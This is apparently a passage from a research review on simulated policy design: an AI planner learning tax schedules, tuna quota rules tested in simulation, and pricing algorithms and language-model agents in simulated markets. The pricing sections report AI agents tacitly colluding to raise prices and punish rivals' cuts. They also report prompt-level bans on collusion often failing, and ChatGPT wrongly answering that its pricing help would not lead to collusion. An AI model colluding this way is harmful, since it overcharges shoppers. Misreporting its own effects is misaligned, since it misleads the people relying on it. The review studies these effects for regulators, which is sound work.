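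No study in this group reports that a public authority adopted a rule because of its findings. The power to act on the findings lies mostly with the companies that run agents. Rehm's ballots apply most directly, since agents already review and approve code and policies that other agents write. The operator of such a system decides what the approving agent sees, so it could require the preview to include conditional effects that have not yet occurred, along with the names of those affected. It could then measure whether approvals change, without having to simulate a fishery.

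## Designing tax brackets and fishing quotas in simulation

A designer can test many rules on simulated agents and keep the one with the best results, instead of leaving the agents to work out their own restraint as in the fishery experiments. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) searched for an income tax this way in *The AI Economist* and presented the result as research, not as a policy. The countries that fish for southern bluefin tuna also tested rules in simulation, and the ones they adopted have guided their catch limits since 2012.

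### A planner that learns to tax

In Gather-Trade-Build, Zheng and colleagues' simulated economy, four or ten agents move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. Building a house uses one unit of each material and earns 10 to 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Every action takes effort. Each agent tries to maximise its utility, which falls with effort and rises with coins, though each extra coin adds less than the last.

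A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, a program called the planner picks a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, from 0% to 100% in five-point increments. At the end of the year, the simulation collects the tax and splits it equally among the agents. The planner can observe what the agents own and trade, but not how skilled they are.

The agents and the planner both learn by trial and error, using neural networks that output a probability for each possible action. The agents learn which actions benefit them under the current taxes, while the planner learns which taxes raise the whole group's welfare once the agents have responded. This two-level learning is unstable because each side keeps changing the other's problem. If random high taxes hit agents that have barely learned to build, they learn that work isn't worthwhile and stop, which leaves the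 planner nothing to learn from. Zheng and colleagues therefore phased in the penalty for effort and then the taxes, trained the agents on many random tax schedules, and started optimising the planner only after about 30 million steps.

Their main measure of welfare multiplies equality by productivity:

$$\text{welfare} = \left(1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{Gini}\right) \times \text{total coins}$$

N is the number of agents. The Gini index is a standard measure of inequality, and the fraction in front of it scales it so that the bracketed term equals 1 when all agents have the same amount and 0 when one agent has everything.

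In an invented example, four agents hold 10, 20, 30 and 140 coins. The total is 200, equality is one third, and welfare, which is the total multiplied by equality, is about 67. A tax then leaves them with 30, 35, 40 and 75 coins. The total falls by a tenth to 180 because the richest agent works less, but equality rises to 0.74 and welfare doubles to 133. By the same measure, the original economy is no better than one in which all four agents hold just under 17 coins, although three of them would be poorer there. Whether these trades are fair is a political question, and using this formula means taking a position on it.

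### The gain over the Saez formula

The main competitor was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, published in 2001, for the best marginal tax rate at income z:

$$\tau(z) = \frac{1 - G(z)}{1 - G(z) + \alpha(z)\,e(z)}$$

G(z) is the weight that society puts on an extra coin for people who earn more than z, and α(z) compares the number of people earning about z with the number earning more. The elasticity, e(z), is the percentage by which people's income grows when the share they keep after tax grows by 1%. If G is 0.4, α is 2 and e is 0.25, the best rate is 0.6/1.1, or 55%. If people respond twice as strongly, so that e is 0.5, the best rate falls to 38%.

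Zheng and colleagues first tested their method in a one-step economy that satisfies the assumptions of the Saez formula, where the planner set nearly the same rates as the formula. In Gather-Trade-Build, the planner beat the Saez tax on equality times productivity by more than 12% with four agents and by 8.6% with ten. On a second measure, the sum of the agents' utilities with more weight given to those with less, the gains were about 8% and 2%. The researchers had searched for the elasticity that suited the Saez tax best, so the baseline was not deliberately weak.

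The planner's advantage came partly from trade. The Saez formula assumes that one person's response to a tax does not change another person's income. In the game, only the most skilled builder earned enough to pay the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins. When that rate rose, the builder bought less wood and stone, their prices fell, and the low-skilled gatherers earned less. A standard regression on the simulated incomes gave an elasticity of 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. This is good evidence that the formula can leave out an important interaction, though it doesn't show how much the formula leaves out in a real economy.

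*The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier working paper, also tested the competing taxes with human players recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. The learned tax had beaten the Saez tax on the main measure, the balance of equality and productivity, when the players were software agents. With people, it roughly matched the Saez tax on that measure and did better on the one that favours the poor.

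### What blocks its use

Zheng and colleagues invented the agents' preferences. They tuned skills and effort costs so that the agents' incomes roughly matched the American income distribution of 2018, but many combinations of skills and preferences can produce the same distribution, and they can imply quite different responses to a new tax. Zheng and colleagues argue that their method escapes the Lucas critique, the objection that patterns in past data break down once a new policy changes how people behave. Their agents do adapt to each new tax, but according to preferences that the researchers wrote, so any error in those preferences carries over into the tax.

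The economy also has no employers, companies or elections, and agents cannot hide income. They can shift it between years, and high earners learned to do this so that more of it was taxed at low rates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the planner ranks above Saez only if people have no responses beyond those the game allows. Real people can also emigrate or set up a company.

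According to the survey, the ranking of taxes also depends on the welfare measure. Zheng and colleagues' planner scored highest on both measures they used, but the order of the other taxes changed. The Saez tax always beat a simplified version of the US federal tax on the utility measure, but the US tax often scored higher on equality times productivity. A government's choice between those two taxes would therefore depend largely on which measure it used.

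The planner also did not find a single schedule that a country could copy. With four agents, it put the highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and low rates on incomes above and below that range. Zheng and colleagues concede that nobody can explain such schedules intuitively. In some versions of the game, water split the map, and the best schedule depended on which agents started on the side with more resources. Zheng and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the method adapts well, but it is also a reason not to apply any particular schedule elsewhere.

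Zheng and colleagues wrote that their results "are not ready to be implemented as real-world policy". They worked for two technology companies and a university, none of which has the power to set taxes. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), fitted a simulation to US pandemic data and likewise did not endorse the learned policies for actual use.

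### Language models as taxpayers

More recent work puts language models in the same roles. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 workers and a planner, all running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Each worker had a short biography and skills drawn from US census data, and chose how many hours to work. Once per 128-step tax year, the planner could move each bracket's rate by up to 20 percentage points.

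Karten and colleagues claim in their abstract to improve on Saez, but their detailed comparison does not support this. With the seven US brackets, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93% over actual US rates, while a Saez-style schedule raised it by 114%. The Saez schedule also did better with three brackets. The planner still contributed to the Saez results, because the researchers found those schedules by adjusting its solution.

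The census data determined what the workers could earn, but their preferences came from written biographies. One describes an entrepreneur for whom higher taxes "feel like a punishment for success". In the seven-bracket test, a worker that judged itself dissatisfied with the tax lost utility, and a mismatch of one bracket could halve it. The planner was therefore partly learning to satisfy opinions that someone had written into a prompt. Karten and colleagues also let workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about a quarter less utility.

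*Think, Speak, Decide* (2025) simulates a government with a larger role, which taxes income and wealth and decides how much to spend. Its simulated households read generated news about the economy before they act. These details make the simulation look more like a country, but they aren't evidence that the households respond as people would, or even that two language models would respond alike.

*Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026) gives reason to doubt the second point. In 4,500 runs, five language models chose among combinations of working hours and income under three tax schedules. When the prompt displayed a score for each option and told the model to maximise it, every model did so. When the instructions contained conflicting objectives, Claude mostly still chose the top-scoring option. GLM mostly deviated from it in one direction, GPT-mini mostly in the opposite direction, and Qwen in both.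 Without the displayed scores, the models' rankings agreed much less with the intended objective. A planner trained on GLM workers could therefore face a different response after an upgrade to another model, even if incomes had looked the same until then.

Researchers have begun to simulate real reforms. *S$^2$-MAS* (2026) simulates how 1,060 urban Chinese households divided extra income between spending and saving after the tax reform of October 2018, which raised the monthly tax-free amount from 3,500 to 5,000 yuan. The simulation starts each household with its real income and savings, then runs September to December twice, with and without the reform. This is closer to calibration than anything in Gather-Trade-Build. However, *S$^2$-MAS* does not establish that these households were absent from the data used to develop the model, so a good match with their real behavior could partly reflect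 memorization.

The choice of modelling method can also affect the results. In *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems*, Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2025) modelled farmers who irrigate and fish in the Amu Darya basin in Central Asia. They built one model with hand-written rules, one with language models acting as farmers, and two that combined language models with game theory. All four used the same simulated river and fish but produced very different collective behaviour, which a designer using only one of them would not have discovered.

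### Testing a quota rule before using it

Fisheries scientists deal with such disagreement through management strategy evaluation, in which they test every candidate rule in every model they consider plausible. These operating models differ on uncertain quantities, such as how many young fish survive. The rule is applied to simulated survey data that contain errors, not to the true number of fish, and the simulated boats may catch more than they should. Managers adopt a rule only after seeing how it performs under these conditions.

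The fishery game shows why the errors matter. Its lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double, up to that limit. Suppose the lake is full but every stock estimate is 20% too high, so the managers believe it holds 120 tons. If they catch 50% of the estimate, they remove 60 tons, and the remaining 40 double to 80. The next month they estimate 96 tons and catch 48, and the stock falls to 64. It shrinks by a fifth each month and is down to 26 tons after six months. If they catch 40% of the estimate instead, they remove 48 tons from the full lake, and the remaining 52 grow back to 100.

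In the first month, fishers land 12 tons more under the 50% rule than under the 40% rule. Over six months, they land 221 tons under the 50% rule and 288 under the 40% rule. The 50% rule would have been sustainable with a correct estimate, so testing it only in a lake with perfect information would be misleading.

The table below adds a more cautious rule and a second problem, boats that exceed the quota by 10%.

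| Rule | Correct estimate | Estimate 20% too high | 20% too high, and boats exceed the quota by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 50% | Stock stays full, catch 50 | Stock shrinks 20% a month | Stock shrinks 32% a month |
| Take 40% | Stock stays full, catch 40 | Stock stays full, catch 48 | Stock shrinks 5.6% a month |
| Take 35% | Stock stays full, catch 35 | Stock stays full, catch 42 | Stock stays full, catch 46 |

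The 40% rule works if the estimate is bad, but fails if the boats also cheat. The 35% rule works even then, but if the estimates are right and the boats obey, it gives up 15 tons of fish every month that they could have safely caught. The simulation can show this trade-off, but someone has to decide how much catch is worth giving up for how much safety before one rule can be called the best.

### Southern bluefin tuna

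Governments set the total catch limit for southern bluefin tuna through the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT), which divides it among its members. Japan and Australia have the largest shares. According to CCSBT, members turned to simulation because their decision-making had broken down. They disagreed about the state of the stock and how to assess it, and they had no agreed way to turn scientific advice into a quota.

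Work on a rule took from 2002 to 2011, according to CCSBT's *Bali Procedure (2011-2020)*. When the members adopted the Bali Procedure, scientists estimated the spawning stock at 3% to 7% of its original size. CCSBT's *Resolution on the Adoption of a Management Procedure* (2011) set the objective of a 70% probability of rebuilding the stock to 20% of its original size by 2035. The members also decided to set the quota for three years at a time and to keep each change between 100 and 3,000 tonnes, which protects fleets from sudden swings. They kept the right to depart from the rule, but only based on information the rule does not already use.

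The Bali Procedure relied partly on aerial counts of young tuna. Because those surveys ended, the commission adopted a new rule in 2019, the Cape Town Procedure, for quotas from 2021. It keeps the old objective and adds a second, a 50% probability of reaching 30% of the original stock by 2035. The rule has three inputs: the number of two-year-old tuna, Japanese longline boats' catch per unit of fishing effort, and the trend in breeding adults, which scientists infer from the number of parent-offspring and half-sibling pairs in DNA samples.

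Scientists count the two-year-olds by "gene tagging". They take a tiny piece of tissue from thousands of live fish, release them, and a year later look for the same DNA in the catch. If they tagged T fish, sampled S fish from the catch and found R matches, the estimated number of fish is

$$N = \frac{T \times S}{R}$$

In 2017 they tagged 6,480 fish, sampled 11,932 from the later catch and found 67 matches, which gives an estimate of 1.15 million two-year-olds. The relative error is about 1/√R, where R is the number of matches, or 12% here. In 2016 there were only 20 matches and the error was about 22%, so the 20% error in the lake example is realistic for a single year. The procedure reduces this error by averaging five years of estimates and giving more weight to years with more matches.

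The three inputs then change the current quota:

$$\text{new quota} = \text{current quota} \times (1 + \Delta_{\text{catch rate}} + \Delta_{\text{adults}}) \times \Delta_{\text{young fish}}$$

CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* (2025) contains the quota calculation for 2027 to 2029. The average number of young fish was 1.83 million, within the 1 to 2.6 million range where the rule makes no change, so the last factor was 1. The trend in adults added 0.008 to the multiplier. The average catch rate was 1.99, above the 1.42 at which the rule starts to raise the quota, and added 0.361. Multiplying the current quota of 20,647 tonnes by 1.37 would have added 7,633 tonnes, but the limit on changes reduced the increase to 3,000 tonnes, making the new quota 23,647 tonnes. Anyone with the three inputs can check this arithmetic, unlike that of the neural network that set taxes.

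Every year, CCSBT's scientific committee checks for "exceptional circumstances". These include data outside the range the scientists used to test the rule, missing data, a change in how fleets fish, and catches above the quota. A full stock assessment follows every three years and a review of the whole procedure every six. The *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure* require the committee to judge how serious the circumstances are before advising any change to the quota, and expressly rule out small adjustments, or "tinkering". In 2012, for example, an aerial survey found very few young fish, but the committee left the quota alone because the scientists had already tested the rule with poor breeding years.

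The safeguard came into use again in 2026 because the 2025 catch rate was high enough to count as exceptional. The same data series had driven the quota increase. According to CCSBT, the committee kept its advice because it judged that the rising catch rate meant a low risk to the stock. This reasoning is questionable, since a fault in the catch-rate data could produce both the surprising value and the reassuring trend. Scientists had raised concerns about the series a year earlier. The separate 2026 stock assessment is better reassurance.

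That assessment puts the stock's reproductive output at 28% of its original level, with a range of 21% to 37%. It was 23% in 2023, with a range of 21% to 29%. The two ranges overlap, so the latest improvement is uncertain. The recovery from about 5% in 2010 is far too large to be a measurement error, although the comparison is approximate because the early figures measure the weight of spawning fish. Quotas rose over the same years, from 9,449 tonnes in 2011 to 20,647 in 2024. CCSBT now expects to reach the 30% target by 2028, seven years early. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the procedure, because there was no second stock managed without it for comparison, and good breeding years may have helped.

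Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share* (2025) quotes Glen Holmes of the Pew Charitable Trusts, a US think tank, who calls the procedure "the gold standard" for tuna. In 2025 the members disputed how to divide the total, not the total itself. The procedure leaves that division to negotiation. Indonesia had less than 6% and wanted a larger share, and the members did not settle the shares for 2027 to 2029 until a year later.

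Indonesia exceeded its catch limits in 2019 and 2020 by a combined 457 tonnes, and CCSBT (2025) describes a plan for it to give up that amount by 2026. To account for unreported catches, the scientists included plausible amounts of illegal fishing in the models they used for testing (CCSBT, 2025).

### From a simulation to an adopted rule

The table sets the two projects side by side.

| Step | Tax planner | Tuna quota rule |
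|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Researchers tuned the game to give a roughly American income distribution | Scientists fit the models to data from the actual stock |
| Competing models | Six variants of one game | Many models that cover the disputed facts about the stock |
| Objective | The researchers chose it | The governments bound by the quota agreed on it |
| Rule fixed in advance | A neural network resets the rates each year, and nobody can explain them simply | A published formula limits the size of each change |
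| Monitoring | None outside the game | Annual data and a full assessment every three years |
| A way to stop | None | A yearly check, after which governments may depart from the rule |

Researchers could supply some of the missing steps for taxes on their own. With enough data and computing time, they could calibrate a tax simulation properly and build ten rival versions of it. They could also restrict the planner to tax schedules that fit on one page. Choosing the objective is different, because a better simulation does not give researchers the authority to do it. The tuna commission had that authority from the start, and a dispute had made its members want a rule.

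The tuna scientists' problem was also easier in one respect, because fish don't change their behaviour to influence next year's quota, whereas the taxpayers in Zheng and colleagues' simulation rearranged their income. AI agents in a market are more like the taxpayers. A regulator that applied the fisheries method to AI agents would need operating models in which the agents learn to exploit the rule, and the AI Economist modelled this well. *Deep mechanism design*, a review of policies learned in this way, suggests that a similar planner could use incentives or penalties to encourage restraint in fisheries.

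### Objections to the fisheries method

One objection is that this approach takes a lot of time and money. The Bali Procedure took nine years to develop, and its successor needs DNA samples from thousands of fish every year. The commission is evidently concerned about the expense, since its 2027 review will consider smaller or less frequent surveys. The effort is probably worthwhile for a valuable tuna shared by eight members, but a small coastal fishery, or a regulator with a hundred software markets to watch, would lack the resources to do this for every case.

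A more serious objection is that testing shows a rule to be robust only under the conditions its models cover. The scientists can test for a bad estimate or a poor breeding year because they anticipated those problems. But the pandemic stopped gene tagging in 2020, and by 2025 nobody had evaluated how missing years affect the Cape Town Procedure. The commission also uses the same operating models to test the rule and to assess the stock. If all the models shared a mistake, the rule could pass its test and the assessment could then show a recovery that was partly an artefact. New data reduce this danger but don't remove it, because scientists interpret the data through the same models.

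Developing a new procedure takes two to three years, and the old one normally stays in force meanwhile. The slow pace is partly deliberate, because if members could reopen a rule whenever they disliked its output, they would return to the quarrels it was meant to end. It also suits a fish that can live for decades. But the owners of AI agents can swap the underlying model overnight, so a rule tested on last year's agents might need retesting before its first three-year period is over, and the yearly check for exceptional circumstances would have to become continuous.

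## Pricing algorithms in simulated markets and at German fuel stations

Companies have long used software to set prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, cite a 2015 sample of more than 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon, in which over a third of the vendors priced automatically. Competition authorities worry that such programs could learn to collude tacitly. Calvano and colleagues tested whether two programs would learn on their own to retaliate against a price cut, rather than assuming retaliation as in the earlier Q-learning example.

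### Two programs in one market

The simulated sellers offer similar but not identical products, which cost 1 each to make. Each shopper buys from one seller or from neither. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the share of shoppers who buy from the first is

$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/\mu}}{e^{(2-p_1)/\mu} + e^{(2-p_2)/\mu} + 1}$$

Here μ measures how much shoppers care about the difference between the products, and it is 0.25 in the baseline. If μ is very small, a slightly lower price attracts nearly all shoppers.

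In each period, both programs simultaneously choose from 15 prices, which range from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Each program receives only the two prices from the previous period. There are 225 such pairs and 15 possible choices after each, so a program keeps 3,375 estimates, one for each combination. It chooses at random at first and experiments less over time. The programs have no access to the demand formula and cannot communicate with each other. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings.

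They measured the outcome with a profit-gain index:

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

π is the average profit per seller, π^N is the competitive profit (at the Nash equilibrium of a single period), and π^M is the profit if one monopolist set both prices. The table works out the index for a market with 100 shoppers.

| Price both sellers charge | Profit per seller | Index |
|---|---|---|
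| 1.47 (competitive) | 22.3 | 0 |
| 1.70 | 30.4 | 0.71 |
| 1.93 (monopoly) | 33.7 | 1 |

A price of 1.70 is halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices but earns 71% of the extra profit available at the monopoly price, because profit hardly changes near that price. An index of 0.7 here therefore means that shoppers pay about half of the possible price increase, not 70%.

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation, and the average index was between 0.70 and 0.90 for every combination. They then studied one combination, with an index of 0.85, in detail.

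High prices alone would not show that the programs had learned to retaliate, so the researchers tested for it directly. Once the programs had settled, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single period, then let it choose freely again. The other program responded by cutting its own price by about 13%, for example from 1.78 to roughly 1.54. The program that had been forced to cut also priced low when its rival responded, just above the rival's price, as if it expected the response. Both then gradually raised their prices, and in most cases they returned to the old level after five to seven periods.

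At a price of 1.78, each seller earns 32.3 per period in the market with 100 shoppers. A seller that makes the most profitable one-time cut, to about 1.61, earns 35.5 in that period. In the next period, both prices are near 1.54 and the seller that cut earns only about 25, so it has gained about 3 and lost about 7, with several more periods of low prices to come. Across the sessions, the low prices that followed made the cut unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

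The programs' response to small price cuts is further evidence of retaliation. After a small cut, both programs went below the newly cut price before their prices recovered. Punishment would explain this further drop, but a simple drift back to the previous level would not.

### Did the programs collude or fail to learn?

The most obvious objection is that the programs learn slowly. With mid-range settings, they took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if they repriced every five minutes. The market would surely change in that time. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), among other critics, doubt that a firm would adopt such a program, because training is long and costly and competitors can exploit the program in the meantime.

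Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise long before the programs settle, and that a firm can train its program in a simulation before using it. They tested the second point by pairing trained programs with new opponents. The index immediately fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of what a program had learned was specific to its old opponent. The index then recovered quickly, and the new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original time, though at a somewhat lower index. This makes training in advance more plausible, but because the original time was eight years, settling with a new opponent could still take most of a year.

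Critics also object that the result depends on the settings. It is fairly robust within Q-learning. The index fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four, to 0.70 when the programs could choose from 100 prices, and to just under 0.60 when one seller entered and left the market at random. Changing the type of program matters more. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested seven other standard learning programs in every possible pairing, with both sellers offering identical products. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings that did not involve a method called UCB ended near the competitive price. Q-learning was not among the seven, so the two studies do not contradict each other, but an authority can't assume that every learning program behaves like the pair in Calvano and colleagues' study.

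The most serious objection is that the programs may keep prices high because they have never discovered that a cut would be profitable. Suppose a program tries a price of 1.60 only when its rival is charging very little. It records 1.60 as a bad price, and if it then stops experimenting, it never corrects the mistake. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, summarizes work by Den Boer and colleagues and by Abada and Lambin showing that too little experimentation can produce prices that look collusive. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov wrote a related paper, *Collusion by Mistake*.

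In an example from Bichler and colleagues, two UCB programs kept their prices near the ceiling, although each tracked only its own profits and so could not deliberately punish a rival's price cut.

Calvano and colleagues give good evidence that poor learning did not cause the high prices in their own experiment. If it had, prices should have stayed high even when retaliation was impossible or pointless. When the researchers made retaliation impossible by removing the programs' memory of past prices, prices fell close to the competitive level. When they made it pointless by reducing the weight on next period's profit to 0.35, the index dropped to 0.16, of which about 0.12 could come from rounding to the 15 available prices. In about half of the sessions, neither program could have earned more by changing its behaviour, given what the other did, and the average loss from imperfect choices was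 only 0.2%.

When Calvano and colleagues reduced the weight on the future still further, the index rose slightly. This does not fit the account above, because more short-sighted sellers should compete harder. They attribute the rise to a disruption of learning, a small-scale example of the problem the critics describe.

If punishment keeps prices high, they can last, because even a better program gains nothing by undercutting. High prices that result from poor learning are less secure, since a better program can undercut them and take the customers. The forced price cut gives good evidence of punishment between Calvano and colleagues' programs, but not between pricing programs in general.

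### Sellers run by a language model

A language model can set plausible prices from the first day, so the objection about learning time does not apply. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same simulated market for 300 periods. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices along with its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers prompted each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or retaliation or revealing that the competitor was a program.

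The researchers compared two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs each. One ended by telling the agent not to take actions that "undermine profitability". The other encouraged it to experiment and included a reminder that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices, with profits close to the monopoly level. Under the second, the average price was 1.69 and the average profit corresponded to an index of about 0.55. When asked, agents with the first prompt also said that lower prices sell more, so the reminder in the second prompt changed the agents' emphasis without giving them new information.

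Fish and colleagues then tested whether writing about price wars affected an agent's prices. They restarted the runs from an early period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by an average of 0.039. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered them by 0.038. Each replacement also erased the agent's other notes, but this can't explain why the two sentences had opposite effects. The results show that what an agent writes in its plans influences its prices. However, only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war, so the experiment identifies one cause among several.

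Evidence of punishment is weaker here than for the Q-learning programs. When one agent's price was 10 cents lower, the other's was only about 1 cent lower in the next period with the first prompt, and about a fifth of a cent lower with the second. When the researchers gave the two agents different prompts, the one with the undercutting prompt earned more than its rival. This suggests that undercutting was not punished much, so some of these high prices may be closer to a failure to compete than to collusion in Calvano and colleagues' sense, although shoppers pay the same in both cases.

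Newer models have not eliminated the effect. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the first prompt with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The average price was 1.79 and the profit index was about 0.43, well below GPT-4's near-monopoly level but well above zero. A careful merchant may not find out about this by asking the model, because when the researchers asked ChatGPT whether its pricing help would lead to collusion, the answer was no.

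Other models can respond differently to the same prompts. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, again with 21 runs per prompt. The first prompt again produced higher prices than the second, and 76% of its runs ended above the competitive level. But under the second prompt, the average price was below the competitive level, whereas GPT-4's had been well above it.

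### Patience, information and the surrounding software

In practice, competing firms will probably give their agents different goals and data. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied these one at a time, mostly with DeepSeek-R1. They made an agent patient or short-sighted by telling it the period over which to maximise profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
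|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of the differences weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model led by keeping the price high and the smaller one followed, though the pair took longer to settle. The peak at three sellers is surprising because theory predicts that more sellers make collusion harder. The baseline may partly explain this, because extra competitors usually lower the competitive price, so the same price is a larger percentage above the baseline.

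Keppo and colleagues' finding on patience conflicts with a result from Fish and colleagues. When Fish and colleagues added to GPT-4's second prompt that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. Their agents wrote about price wars even more often, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to the future. The two studies used different models, and Keppo and colleagues gave each agent a specific period over which to maximise profit, while Fish and colleagues stated only a general preference. An authority should therefore not expect prices to fall when agents are told only vaguely to care less about the future.

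The software that connects a language model to a market also affects the prices it sets. Bichler and colleagues compared two versions of this software in a market with identical products, where the competitive price is roughly equal to the cost. When two agents each read the full price history, including the rival's prices, and chose a new price every period, they kept prices high. When each agent instead read a summary of its own profits every 25 periods and then specified how often to charge each price, prices moved toward the competitive level.

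When the two kinds of agent competed, high prices could return in a different form. An agent that chose a price every period set a high one, and its rival learned to charge slightly less and take the customers. The first agent then briefly cut its price to win some of them back before raising it again. These prices never settle, so a single equilibrium price would be a misleading summary. They also mean that inspecting the model and the prompt isn't enough to predict what a pricing agent will charge.

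### Telling the agents to compete

Prompt wording affects prices, but the evidence on whether instructions forbidding collusion work is mixed. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion. In Garra's market, a warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* found that a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, while an external enforcement system did. Agents in that study chose quantities instead of prices, and there were 90 runs under each form of governance, so it isn't a direct repeat of the others. These results give a regulator little reason to accept a sentence in a prompt as a safeguard.

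Garra also tried two stronger measures. A simulated regulator that charged agents for expected damages brought prices under the first prompt close to the competitive level. Adding a third seller that chose its prices at random pushed them below the competitive level for three sellers. These results show that incentives and market structure can influence prices more than instructions do, but neither measure is ready for use. No business would want to set its prices at random. To charge damages based on the overcharge, a real authority would have to estimate the competitive price, which can be calculated exactly only in the simulation.

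### Does a mix of models protect shoppers?

If collusion depends on similar reasoning among sellers, it should be less likely in a market with several AI providers. Lee tested this with four sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four providers: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. Lee ran 11 combinations of these models 20 times each, with 200 periods per run. The demand formula was the same as before, but with four sellers the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

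| Four sellers | Profit index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| All Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| All DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| All GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers made less than the competitive profit because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying. Four of the 20 all-Gemini runs had a similar problem, with prices staying at 3.00, Gemini's opening price in every run. An authority that looked only for unusually high profits would miss these markets, even though they had the highest prices.

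Mixing the models did not reliably lower the index. It averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with one model, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Shoppers did best in the market with one of each model, where the index was 0.38 below the average of the four single-model markets. The probability of a gap at least that large by chance was 0.017, but Lee tested seven mixtures, and correcting for this raises the probability to 0.117. The same correction also leaves the increase in the Gemini and Claude mixture statistically uncertain, while the differences between models are much clearer.

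In Lee's markets, if three sellers charge the monopoly price and the fourth drops to 1.50, the fourth seller's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 per shopper. After the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude cut their own prices only 22% and 18% of the time when a rival newly undercut them, so undercutting would usually have gone unpunished. DeepSeek did undercut, and in mixed markets it earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini did the most to keep prices up but earned less than DeepSeek and Claude, which priced below it. A rule that penalizes whichever firm raised the price could therefore miss the firm that profited most.

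Lee's results differ from those of Keppo and colleagues, who found prices only 11% above the competitive level with four sellers, mostly because of the models used. Lee's four DeepSeek sellers charged 1.51, or 13% above the competitive price of 1.33, which is close to Keppo and colleagues' figure for another DeepSeek model. The four Claude sellers charged 44% above it. The quantity-setting experiment in *Institutional AI* supports Lee's finding on mixing models, since pairs from different providers colluded about as much as identical pairs. Keppo and colleagues saw collusion break down when they paired a language model with a Q-learning program, but those differ far more than two language models do. This evidence gives little support to a policy of encouraging firms to buy from different AI providers.

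### Margins at German fuel stations

Simulations can show that pricing programs are able to keep prices high, but finding out whether prices rose when firms began to use them requires market data. German fuel stations are well suited to such research because they must report every price change to a federal price-transparency office. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these prices to study what happened after pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017.

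Stations do not announce when they adopt pricing software, so Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from abrupt changes in behaviour, such as how often a station changed its price and how quickly it reacted to rivals. A station may also adopt software because its local market is already changing, which would make it hard to separate the software's effect from the market's. To reduce this problem, they relied on adoption across the station's brand, which depends more on headquarters than on local conditions.

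The clearest comparison comes from places with two competing stations. According to Lee's summary, margins there rose after both stations had adopted the software, but not when only one had. This is evidence against the simplest innocent explanation, that the software only helps a station judge local demand, because better judgment should benefit a station even if its rival has no software.

The researchers could see prices but not the programs that set them, so they could not tell how the margins rose. The two stations' programs may have learned to punish price cuts, as Calvano and colleagues' programs did. Alternatively, the stations may have bought software with similar built-in rules from the same supplier, or a manager may have chosen settings that avoid price wars. Learning from scratch at the pumps is the least likely explanation, because 850,000 periods of learning would take more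 than a century even at 20 price changes a day. Errors in the inferred adoption dates would also make the comparison less reliable, since the researchers would count some stations as adopters too early, too late or by mistake.

In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) studied online retailers that sold the same allergy medicines but updated their prices at different intervals. They show that prices can rise for all sellers just because some adopt faster pricing technology than others.

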